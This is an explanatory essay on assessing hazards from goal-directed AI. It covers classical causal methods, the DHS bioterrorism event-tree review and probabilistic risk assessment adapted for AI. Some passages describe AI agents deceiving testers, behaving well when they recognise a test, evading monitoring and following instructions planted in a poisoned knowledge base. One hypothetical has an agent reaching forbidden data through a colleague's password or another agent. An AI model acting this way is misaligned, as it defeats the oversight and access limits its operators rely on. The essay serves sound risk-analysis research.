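# Assessing hazards from goal-directed AI: causal risk analysis, its limits and the alternatives

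## How risk is assessed, and why goal-directed systems make it harder

Risk assessment means working out what harm a machine or an activity could cause, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether people should accept it. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed its numerical methods in the mid-twentieth century, and the chemical industry later refined them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now extend the practice to artificial intelligence, calling on developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the rules largely do not specify how to do this.

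Most available methods are forms of causal risk analysis, in which an assessor starts with a known property or failure of a system and traces specified steps from it to a harm. This is harder for a system that pursues goals, because it can reach the same harm by steps that nobody specified. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is and what assessors should do about it.

### Stages and classical techniques

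ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, splits assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Assessors first look for sources of risk and the events those sources could set off, then work out causes, consequences and likelihood, and finally compare the result with a limit fixed beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two such limits. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, so the companies are using what a model can do as a stand-in for the probability and size of a harm.

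A hazard, such as high voltage, is a property, condition or state of a system that can cause harm if something activates it. A risk pathway is one sequence of steps from the hazard to the harm. For example, worn insulation exposes a live wire, a worker touches it, and the current stops the worker's heart. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) add in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a proper description should also name the background conditions and the points where a barrier could hold or fail.

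It is less clear whether a goal can be a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), raises the question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any system or only in a superintelligent one that schemes. The danger of such a goal depends on what the system can do to reach it, unlike high voltage, which is dangerous whatever anyone intends.

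Four techniques come up again and again:

- To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backward, joining causes with AND and OR gates. For example, a reactor core overheats if the main pump AND the backup pump fail.
- To draw an event tree, an analyst starts from an initiating event and works forward, with a branch wherever a safeguard succeeds or fails. After a coolant leak, emergency cooling either starts or does not, and the branches end in safe shutdown or core damage.
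- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part. For each part the analyst lists the possible failures and, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains, rates their severity, likelihood and chance of detection to get a priority number. Touzet and colleagues give an AI example: training on human ratings may fail by rewarding answers that trick the raters.
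- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a process. "No flow" in a cooling pipe prompts the team to ask what could stop the flow and what would follow.

Analysts also use the trees to calculate how often an accident should be expected. If a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails after one break in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten, the expected frequency of a release is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or once in a million years. Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. If one earthquake can break both the pipe and the cooling system, an analyst who treats the two failures as independent will greatly underestimate the frequency of a release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of this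 method.

All of this depends on causal technical understanding, which means knowing the parts of a system, how each part fails and how the failures combine. Reactor engineers have that knowledge because people designed the parts, but developers of large AI models mostly lack it. Touzet and colleagues point out that a training procedure fits billions or trillions of internal values to data, so nobody has a blueprint of the resulting logic. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is a problem for the classical methods, because their users must be able to specify the failure modes in advance.

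### Carrying the techniques over to AI

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, made an early attempt to apply risk assessment techniques from other fields systematically to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They collected more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommended ten. They did not recommend fault trees and event trees as separate techniques, although Barrett and Baum had applied both to an AI takeover scenario in 2017. Koessler and Schuett thought the trees too simple, since they reduce interconnected technical, economic and political causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. They did include some related techniques, such as the bow tie diagram, which puts an event's causes on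 one side and its consequences on the other, but warned that these were simple too. They also said that the ten techniques would not be sufficient, and told companies to test their models directly for dangerous abilities and tendencies.

Three years later, in April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the standard identification techniques, including HAZOP and FMEA, and found that engineers had developed them for bounded, deterministic systems. A general-purpose model has no short list of functions to which a team could apply guidewords. Its effects can also be non-linear because causes feed back on one another, as when competing companies each cut testing because the others have. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying such interactions, and risks that are still unknown, as an open problem. They class it as a misfit with established risk management rather than a result of careless implementation.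 Teams can consult published risk taxonomies and incident databases, but a taxonomy can give a false impression of completeness, and the databases over-represent incidents that attracted attention.

The review found another gap in the companies' own safety frameworks, which focus on capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) and pay less systematic attention to affordances (the tools and permissions available to it).

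Most of these complaints would apply to any large, opaque system, such as a financial market. Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that changes with circumstances so as to keep producing the same kind of outcome. It creates a separate problem, which would remain even if the system were small and its rules completely known.

### The chess engine

Chess illustrates the problem. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move, but they could still predict that it would steer the game towards a win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds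 It, makes the same observation about Stockfish 17, a much stronger engine.

Arbital adds a thought experiment in which a person assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make at every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person's forecast for any single move is the same for both opponents, yet the person expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the person overlooked, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The probabilities of the individual moves therefore leave out some of what the person knows about the game. An analyst who estimates each step of an event tree and multiplies the estimates together leaves out the same kind of knowledge, and in effect treats the system as if it were RandomBlue.

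A weak player who tries to list every way of losing to the chess engine might include a mate on the back rank, a fork that wins the queen and a lost pawn ending. The player guards against all of these and loses in some other way. The engine's code and the position on the board still determine each of its moves, and a patient programmer could trace the calculation afterwards. The If Anyone Builds It page states that the result follows entirely from the rules and the moves. The player, however, cannot work through all the consequences. The argument is therefore about listing the routes to a bad outcome in advance, and accepting it does not require believing that goals act without causes.

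There is a second effect, which is easier to see in symbols. Take a set of routes that exclude one another and write the probability of harm as p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. If an engineer fits a better valve on the first route, p₁ falls and the other terms stay where they were. If the system takes whichever route works, blocking the first one raises some of the others. An incomplete list makes the total too low in both cases, and participants in the expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues ran suspected that many current AI risk estimates are only lower bounds for this reason. With a goal-directed system the assessor will also overrate the safeguard. (Adversarial risk analysis, which models an opponent's decision and derives the probability of each action from it, is one attempt to deal with this.)

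The chess analogy is limited because we can be confident that the engine will win only if we know its goal and know that it is the stronger player, and we may know neither about an AI agent in a company's network. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. An AI system with few tools and a narrow task may be similar enough that a list of its possible routes would be nearly complete, which is one reason to consider affordances.

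Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to turn the chess argument into a general proof. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. But a less intelligent person can still predict some decisions. A beginner can predict a forced recapture, and anybody with a copy of Stockfish can learn its next move by running the copy on the same position. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. People do roughly the same thing as running a copy when they test an AI model before release. Such a test works to the extent that the copy faces the same situation as the original and treats it in the same way.

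### Predicting from goals

A person who expects Stockfish to win is using another method of prediction, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in 1971 in *Intentional Systems*, with a chess computer as the main example. One can predict what a machine will do from its physical make-up, or from its design, assuming it works as designed. The third method, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to attribute goals and beliefs to the machine and ask what a rational agent with those goals and beliefs would do. This method does not require the machine to really have goals. The test given in *The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University course page on Dennett, is whether treating the machine as if it had goals yields good predictions, and good chess computers pass.

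Dennett remarked that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. Fault trees and FMEA also suit breakdowns, since both examine what happens when something breaks, but a goal-directed system can do harm while every part works as it should.

A weakness of the intentional stance is that the assessor has to pick the right goal. Which systems count as goal-directed is also unsettled. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes an agent that searches through its possible actions for those beginning with the letter A. Few people would call this agent goal-directed, even though it searches and selects.

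Assessors who don't know a system's final goal can still get some help from considering its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a blogger who tries to write a good post in order to gain subscribers. Some instrumental goals, such as gaining access to resources or staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces this line of thought to work by Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. A list of things that a system would find useful is much shorter than a list of the ways to get them, which makes the assessor's task somewhat easier. Assessors have less reason to expect these instrumental goals in a system that pursues its goals only weakly or only within one task.

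Strategic adaptation, in which a system changes its actions in response to the safeguards or tests it faces, makes risk even harder to assess. Touzet and colleagues describe human phishing attackers who learn from 100 failed attempts before making the next one. A model that treats the attempts as independent therefore underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. An AI system that adapted to its tests would undermine the comparison between the copy and the original. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) explains that a system with a bad objective may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. It also cautions that the evidence for deliberate scheming was still limited and hard to interpret. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose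 AI*, later found several independent demonstrations of strategic deception, mostly in artificial settings. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Three positions

Someone who accepts the chess argument could still hold that causal analysis is enough if analysts extend it. Jackson and colleagues describe ways to do this, such as modelling the defenders' responses and the feedback between attack and defence, or simulating the agents. They consider this feasible, though it would add many more parameters and more uncertainty. There is also a good argument that an assessor does not need to know every route to harm. If all routes pass through a few points, the assessor only needs to know and guard those points. For example, a program cannot send a file over a network without a connection. This position would be hard to defend if harm came about by a route that competent analysts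 who knew the parts well had neither listed nor blocked at such a point.

A more common view is that causal analysis needs to be supplemented by procedures that start from a system's goals, abilities and opportunities. Koessler and Schuett came close to this view in 2023 when they called for direct tests of models. In a recent example, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, and found that the combined score tracked how often the models failed in simulations. They built the simulated scenarios from the same traits they scored, so the result is weaker evidence about situations that nobody designed. Such procedures are worth adding if they identify hazards that causal analysis missed.

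The most pessimistic position is that no procedure can adequately assess some systems. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe, though he thinks people can still make it safer, and no other industry has to meet a standard of complete safety. Uuk and colleagues make a more practical argument, based on grading 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a measure of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies carried over well to real deployment. They suggest that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test realistic enough to settle the matter. If they are right, waiting will not produce the missing evidence, and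 regulators will have to decide without an adequate assessment whether to permit such a system, confine it to narrow tasks or refuse it.

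## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: event trees and attackers who choose

Counter-terrorism analysts had to assess goal-directed opponents well before AI developers did. In 2004 a presidential directive called for an assessment of the biological weapons threat to the United States every two years, and in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced one using event trees. At the department's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee to review the method. In its September 2008 report, the committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. One of the main reasons was that the event trees treated terrorists' choices as random events.

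### How the tree worked

DHS took event trees from nuclear power. Richard Denning of Battelle, the contractor, told the committee that carrying the method over from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) later released.

The assessment covered 28 pathogens and toxins. The tree divided an attack into 17 stages, starting with how often a group would try, followed by its choice of target, agent and method. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review, classes 12 of these stages as attackers' choices and the other five as chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. The full tree could have had about a billion paths, so DHS analysed each agent separately. The largest resulting tree had 192,928 scenarios.

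Experts gave a range of probabilities for every branch, whether it stood for a terrorist choosing a target or the police intercepting a shipment. For each biological agent, the software drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges, multiplied the probabilities along each path and weighted the path's expected deaths by the result. A typical path had a probability of around one in ten billion and could end in tens of thousands of deaths. The main output was a ranking of the 28 agents by risk.

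### What the committee objected to

The committee's central objection was that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists discovered that one of the agents was far deadlier than anyone thought, the tree's estimate of deaths per attack would go up. Its probability that terrorists choose that agent would stay the same, even though real terrorists would presumably become more interested in it. Analysts can treat a storm as random because storms don't respond to flood walls. The committee accepted that an expert could in principle think through the attackers' whole decision and then state a probability. But it considered this very difficult because the decision is so complex, and it saw no evidence that anyone had done it.

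The National Research Council also found that DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 agents, so that the risks added up to one, and had not published the total. If a new alarm system cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published numbers would change. The formula for repeated attacks was also wrong. If terrorists have a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, but the formula gave 1.25. The committee doubted that any formula could have fixed this part of the tree, because both sides would change their behaviour after a first attack and the old probabilities would no longer apply.

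In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Research Council committee recommended that DHS supplement its event trees with models in which terrorists choose, and described three. The simplest keeps the existing tree but follows the branch with the highest expected damage wherever a terrorist has a decision to make. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attackers see them and pick the most damaging attack their resources allow, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The third uses game theory, drawing the payoffs at random many times and counting how often each choice comes out best. The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win.

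### An example with three routes

An invented example shows how much the attacker's choice can matter. The attacker can take one of three routes, A, B or C, and a successful attack by any of them causes a loss of 100. Experts put the probability of an attempt at 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and the probability that an attempt succeeds at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 respectively. The event tree gives an expected loss of (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4) × 100 = 46.

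The defender then spends the whole budget on A, cutting its success probability to 0.1. In the tree, the expected loss falls by 24, to 22. But an attacker who always takes the route most likely to succeed would have used A before and now switches to B or C, so the expected loss falls by only 10, from 50 to 40.

The tree can also make the defender buy the wrong defence. Say the same budget could instead bring the success probability of all three routes down to 0.3:

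| Defence | Expected loss in the event tree | Expected loss if the attacker takes the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 50 |
| Everything on A | 22 | 40 |
| Spread over A, B and C | 30 | 30 |

According to the event tree, the defender should spend the whole budget on A, but spreading it works better against an attacker who chooses the route. Fixing the routes one at a time doesn't help much either. If the defender then cuts B's success probability to 0.1 as well, the tree's estimate drops from 22 to 13, but the attacker moves to C and the expected loss stays at 40.

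An analyst could correct the tree by asking the experts for new probabilities after each change. If they now put the probability of an attempt at 0 for A and 0.5 each for B and C, the tree gives the correct figure of 40. But to reach those numbers, the experts have to work out what the attacker will do, which is the analysis the committee wanted DHS to carry out explicitly.

### How the probabilities can mislead

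Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox took the criticism further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox 2011). They argued that expert probabilities can mislead even if the experts are unbiased and well calibrated. They imagine an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker skips the two ranked most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, and the two ranked least likely, because they may well fail, and carries out the third. Whatever ranking the experts produce will then be wrong. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and copies their top choice, any ranking will come true, even a random one.

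Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. A conventional analysis would assume that the attacker will choose B and put everything into defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it won't and try A instead. Defending only against B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence would save 576,000.

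The probability of an attack by plan A is 0.4 in this version. It would be 0 if the attacker could learn nothing useful, and 0.3 if the attacker could research both plans and preferred A when both would work. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out has no good reason to choose one of these numbers. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss across all of them.

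Records of past attacks can also mislead. In a third example, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so A looks like the greater danger. But elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. Strengthening the defences against A would push both groups towards B, which works better for them.

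These toy cases prove that the method can fail, but not that the 2006 ranking was wrong. For evidence about real experts, Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting and report that expert judgements of such events were slightly less useful than random guesses.

### The defence of probabilistic methods

DHS disputed much of the review. In its response to a draft, DHS (2008) wrote that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they supplied the probabilities, though the committee understood that most of the experts who supplied them worked for Battelle. DHS conceded one mathematical mistake but said it had not affected the results. It also said that a simpler decision analysis, run in parallel, confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking.

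DHS also had a good objection to the committee's own models, in which attackers always find the most damaging attack. The government had spent a decade modelling the consequences of such attacks and still could not always predict them accurately, so a terrorist group was unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need data on how much damage the attackers *expect* to cause, and DHS said that none existed.

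Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell polled seven risk experts for the department. Five agreed that event trees and related methods are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the two who had reservations wanted to add other approaches without dropping the probabilistic ones. The question was about the method in general, and not all of the experts knew the 2006 assessment. In a note that DHS released with the results, Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, in terrorism as in engineering. They added that analysts must reassess the probabilities whenever a new defence is introduced.

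Both sides therefore accepted that a new defence changes the probability of each attack, but they disagreed about whether experts could estimate the new probabilities by judgement. Ezell later called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge that terrorists have and analysts lack. Updating the estimates would also take a lot of work, because the 2006 tree needed thousands of probabilities for each agent, and experts would have to re-estimate the affected ones for every defence the government wanted to compare. Publicly, DHS promised to incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

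### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis goes some way towards meeting both complaints. It derives the probability of each attack from a model of the attacker, as the committee wanted, and it allows for attackers who are badly informed, as DHS wanted. It also avoids an assumption common in game theory, that each side knows what the other believes and wants. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider that assumption unrealistic in areas such as counter-terrorism, where opponents conceal information. The analyst takes the defender's side and proceeds as follows:

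1. Model the opponent's decision, including the available options, what the opponent can see before choosing, and the rule for choosing. The opponent might maximise expected gain, for example, or try to outguess the defender.
2. Put probability distributions on whatever is unknown about the opponent, chiefly how much the opponent values each outcome (its utilities) and how likely the opponent thinks each outcome is.
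3. Draw one set of utilities and beliefs from these distributions, work out what an opponent with those utilities and beliefs would do, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a given attack is the estimated probability of that attack.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate the expected result of each possible defence, and choose the best.

The analyst looks for the defence d that maximises the sum, over all attacks a and outcomes s, of u(d, a, s) × p(s | d, a) × π(a). Here u is the defender's utility, p is the probability of an outcome given the defence and the attack, and π(a) is the probability of the attack from step 3. If the attacker can see the defence before acting, the analyst has to simulate π again for each defence.

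In the three-route example, suppose the analyst is sure that the attacker will take whichever route seems most likely to succeed, but puts the chance that the attacker will notice the new defence on A at 70%. In about 70% of the runs the attacker takes B or C, and in the rest the attacker tries A and mostly fails. The expected loss is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10, or 31. Spreading the budget gives an expected loss of 30 whether or not the attacker notices, so the analyst narrowly prefers that. If the analyst had put the chance at 50%, the expected loss from defending only A would have been 25, and the analyst would have recommended defending only A.

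The method is therefore only as good as its model of the opponent. According to Banks and colleagues, π is the hardest quantity to obtain in practice. The analyst is uncertain about the opponent's goals, beliefs and decision rule. If the opponent tries to predict the defender, the analyst must also model that prediction, and each further level of prediction adds more quantities to estimate.

### From terrorists to AI agents

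The committee's main criticism also applies to a probabilistic risk assessment adapted for AI, if the AI agent can observe safeguards and change its route in response. The closest human parallel may be the disloyal employee. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to insiders who have legitimate access, know the defences and may remain unidentified even after the organisation has discovered the damage. It lists earlier uses of the method against insurgents, pirates and cyber-attackers, but the list predates today's AI agents, so it does not show whether anyone has since used the method against such agents.

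The analogy is weakest on goals. The committee could cite a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to do as much damage as possible, and intelligence agencies had past attacks to study. A newly trained AI model has no comparable history, and it may behave differently from the model before it. It also may not be an adversary. An agent might delete a company's backups to make room for its own files without trying to cause a loss, and an analyst who assumed that it wanted to cause one would probably look for the danger elsewhere. But a developer can run an AI model thousands of times and count what it does, which nobody can do with a terrorist group. Those counts could replace the simulated choices in step 3 if the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

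An assessor who knows nothing about the opponent's goals can still plan for the worst case. The National Research Council pointed out that if terrorists want something other than the greatest possible damage, the defender does better than the model predicts. In the three-route example, the expected loss once A is defended cannot exceed 40, whatever the attacker wants. But this limit holds only if A, B and C are the only routes. Adversarial risk analysis and the committee's optimisation models need a complete list of routes as much as event trees do. Red teaming is the only suggestion in the review that could reveal a missing route. The committee considered it a relatively inexpensive way for decision-makers to learn what they had overlooked about their opponents, but warned that it does not show them how to divide a budget between defences.

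## Probabilistic risk assessment adapted for AI

The method that DHS borrowed from nuclear power is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace the ways an accident could happen and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most thorough attempt to adapt this kind of assessment to general-purpose AI. The researchers, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, turned their framework into a spreadsheet for developers, evaluators and regulators to fill in. When the paper came out, the spreadsheet was still an early test version and they had not yet published a full case study.

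They acknowledge that an AI system can "actively generate novel failure paths not captured in standard event sequence diagrams". Engineers can work out how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but an AI system may discover and exploit a way of failing that nobody knew about. The framework is therefore a good test of how far causal risk analysis can be extended.

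### From aspects to hazards

Assessors start from a list of the system's characteristics, which Wisakanto and colleagues call aspects. There are four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reasoning, planning and acting without supervision.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects, such as software security or biology.
- Affordances include its tools, its access rights and the speed and scale at which it runs.
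- Impact domains are the places where harm ends up, in individuals, societies or the biosphere.

A risk pathway starts in one of the first three categories and ends in the fourth. The categories contain about 60 aspects, with individual hazards listed under them. The authors don't claim the list of hazards is complete. They expect assessors to add to it from incident databases and catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of the techniques hackers use.

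For each aspect, assessors then ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They also look at combinations. For example, good logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could together allow an attack that no two of them would allow.

For each aspect, assessors have to consider hazards from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and hazards from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. In one of the framework's competence examples, a system draws on several fields to devise a new kind of scam, which criminals use to steal about $20 million. In an incompetence example, a system overlooks important considerations in a high-risk field and causes losses of $500 billion. The two can combine, as when a system that plans well but has a poor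 understanding of safety guidelines efficiently carries out an unsafe plan.

This improves on fault trees and FMEA, which are mainly used to find things that break. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the harms from a system's competence to be larger than those from its failures, and harder to predict, because a system can achieve a goal in many ways that nobody specified.

### One pathway from start to finish

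Assessors trace pathways forward from an aspect, asking what it could lead to, and backward from a harm, asking what would have to be true for it to happen. They might use an event tree for the forward pass and a fault tree for the backward pass. The backward pass can find pathways that the forward pass missed.

The framework's worked example is an AI agent that looks things up in a knowledge base, which an attacker poisons with a planted document. Wisakanto and colleagues give no probabilities for it, so the ones below are invented. Each covers one year and is conditional on the steps before it.

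| Element of the pathway | In the example | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent manages its own data and can take in outside documents | (given) |
| First hazard | An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions | 0.3 |
| Intermediate step | The agent adds the document to its knowledge base | 0.5 |
| Propagation | The agent retrieves the document during a routine query and follows the instructions | 0.4 |
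| Final hazard | The agent forwards sensitive data to the attacker | 0.5 |
| Harm to privacy and security | The breach causes between $10 million and $200 million of damage | 0.1 |

The product is 0.003, or about one in 330. Assessors report a likelihood band rather than the number itself. There are nine bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and this product falls in level 6, which runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues set the severity boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, and so on) and rounding, so they are a convention.

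A lookup table then turns the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. This breach has likelihood level 6 and severity level 1, which gives a risk level of 3. If there were also a 1% chance that the stolen data caused more than $200 million of damage, that outcome would have a probability of 0.0003. It would be less likely but more severe, and its risk level would also be 3.

Each probability needs a written justification. For example, if a red team got past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, assessors could use that rate as partial evidence for the probability of one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real use. Assessors working in a team make their estimates separately, discuss any large differences and keep the highest estimate that still seems reasonable.

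The final report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. It also sorts the results by six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate table gives the number of scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log records the reasoning behind them.

Using the highest level prevents an average from hiding a serious risk. But many moderate risks can add up without changing the report card. Suppose ten scenarios each have a one in 200 chance of killing at least 700 people, and no two can happen together. Each has a risk level of 5, so the report card shows a 5. The chance that one of them happens is one in 20, which would be level 6 if the assessors had treated them as one scenario. The bands also hide modest improvements. If a better filter halved the chance of the data breach,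 from 0.003 to 0.0015, the risk level would still be 3.

### What happens when the system picks the route

Wisakanto and colleagues name goal-directed behaviour, strategic adaptation and deception as challenges for the assessor. Their list of aspects includes autonomy, situational awareness and persistence of intent, which assessors examine in the same way as the others. For instance, assessors might ask how well a system would have to combine its reasoning skills before it could deceive people strategically. Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest tracking deceptive ability over time and repeating the assessment if that ability suddenly increases.

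Deception is a bigger problem than this treatment suggests, because it can make the evidence about every other hazard unreliable. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, the red team's success rate will be too low in every estimate that uses it. The framework has assessors record the quality of their evidence, but it has no rule for how much to raise an estimate when the model may have been deceiving its testers. An appendix lists "deception vector analysis" and "power-seeking analysis" as techniques without explaining how to do either. The framework also has no separate category for propensities, although it includes misalignment among the mechanisms by which harm can spread.

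Two parts of the framework help with routes to harm that nobody has listed. In the first, assessors consider what each aspect would make possible at its highest level. An assessor who considers what an agent could do with unrestricted internet access may decide to remove that access without predicting any particular misuse.

The second is the argument from inability. If every route to a harm requires some ability that the system lacks, the system can't cause that harm, even by a route the analysis didn't list. But it is hard to show that an ability is missing. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests only set a lower bound on what a system can do, because testers may fail to elicit an ability it has.

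The framework deals less well with a system that switches routes. For example, an agent might need data it isn't allowed to read. It could use a colleague's saved password (route A) or get another agent with wider permissions to fetch the data (route B). If assessors put the chance of a serious breach within a year at one in 50 for A and one in 500 for B, both at the lowest severity level, the risk level is 4 for A and 3 for B. The report card therefore shows a 4.

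The company then deletes all saved passwords, which closes route A and lowers the risk level on the report card to 3. But if the agent now takes route B whenever it would have taken A, the chance of a breach by B rises to about one in 45, so the correct risk level is still 4.

An assessor who thought of this could re-estimate B. The framework also offers optional diagrams of a system's decisions, and it requires assessors to write down their key assumptions, so a reviewer might notice the mistake. But no step in the framework requires assessors to work out which route the system would take next, as adversarial risk analysis does for a human attacker. Its authors accept that it can't deal completely with risks nobody has thought of. In their own comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high on seven of nine criteria and low on enforcing objectivity.

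### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

Other researchers want numbers instead of bands. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared two ways of getting them, drawing on their workshop with 22 experts. Developers of each method co-wrote the paper, as did Wisakanto.

Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed scenario-based risk estimation in 2025. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They estimate the yearly damage without AI, then how much AI would add. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $3 million. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $6 million a year. If AI brings in ten more groups and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $13.5 million a year.

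Experts look at how a model scores on a benchmark and estimate a range for what a real attacker could do with a model that good. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a range for the yearly damage. The method needs a breakdown of the attack into steps, historical data for the baseline, benchmarks relevant to each step, and experts who can connect the two. An application to cyberattacks used steps from MITRE ATT&CK and benchmarks from Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks.

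The second method, which Krystal Jackson and others proposed in 2026, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include the attackers' skill, the AI model's abilities and the state of the defences. For each variable, the analyst fills in a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The network is then used to calculate the probability that a threat crosses some limit, such as the point at which a company must pause deployment. When there is new evidence about one variable, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

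A Bayesian network needs fewer details about each attack than a scenario model, but it needs an agreed causal diagram and many conditional probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. When data are scarce, experts have to supply most of these probabilities.

In return, the network can represent steps that tend to succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose each of these steps has a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. But if half of AI models succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half succeed 10% of the time, each step still succeeds 50% of the time overall, yet both succeed 41%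 of the time (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01).

A network could also include a variable for the route an agent takes, with the company's safeguards among its causes. That would correct the mistake in the password example if analysts knew how the agent chooses. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't show the agent and the company repeatedly responding to each other unless analysts extend it.

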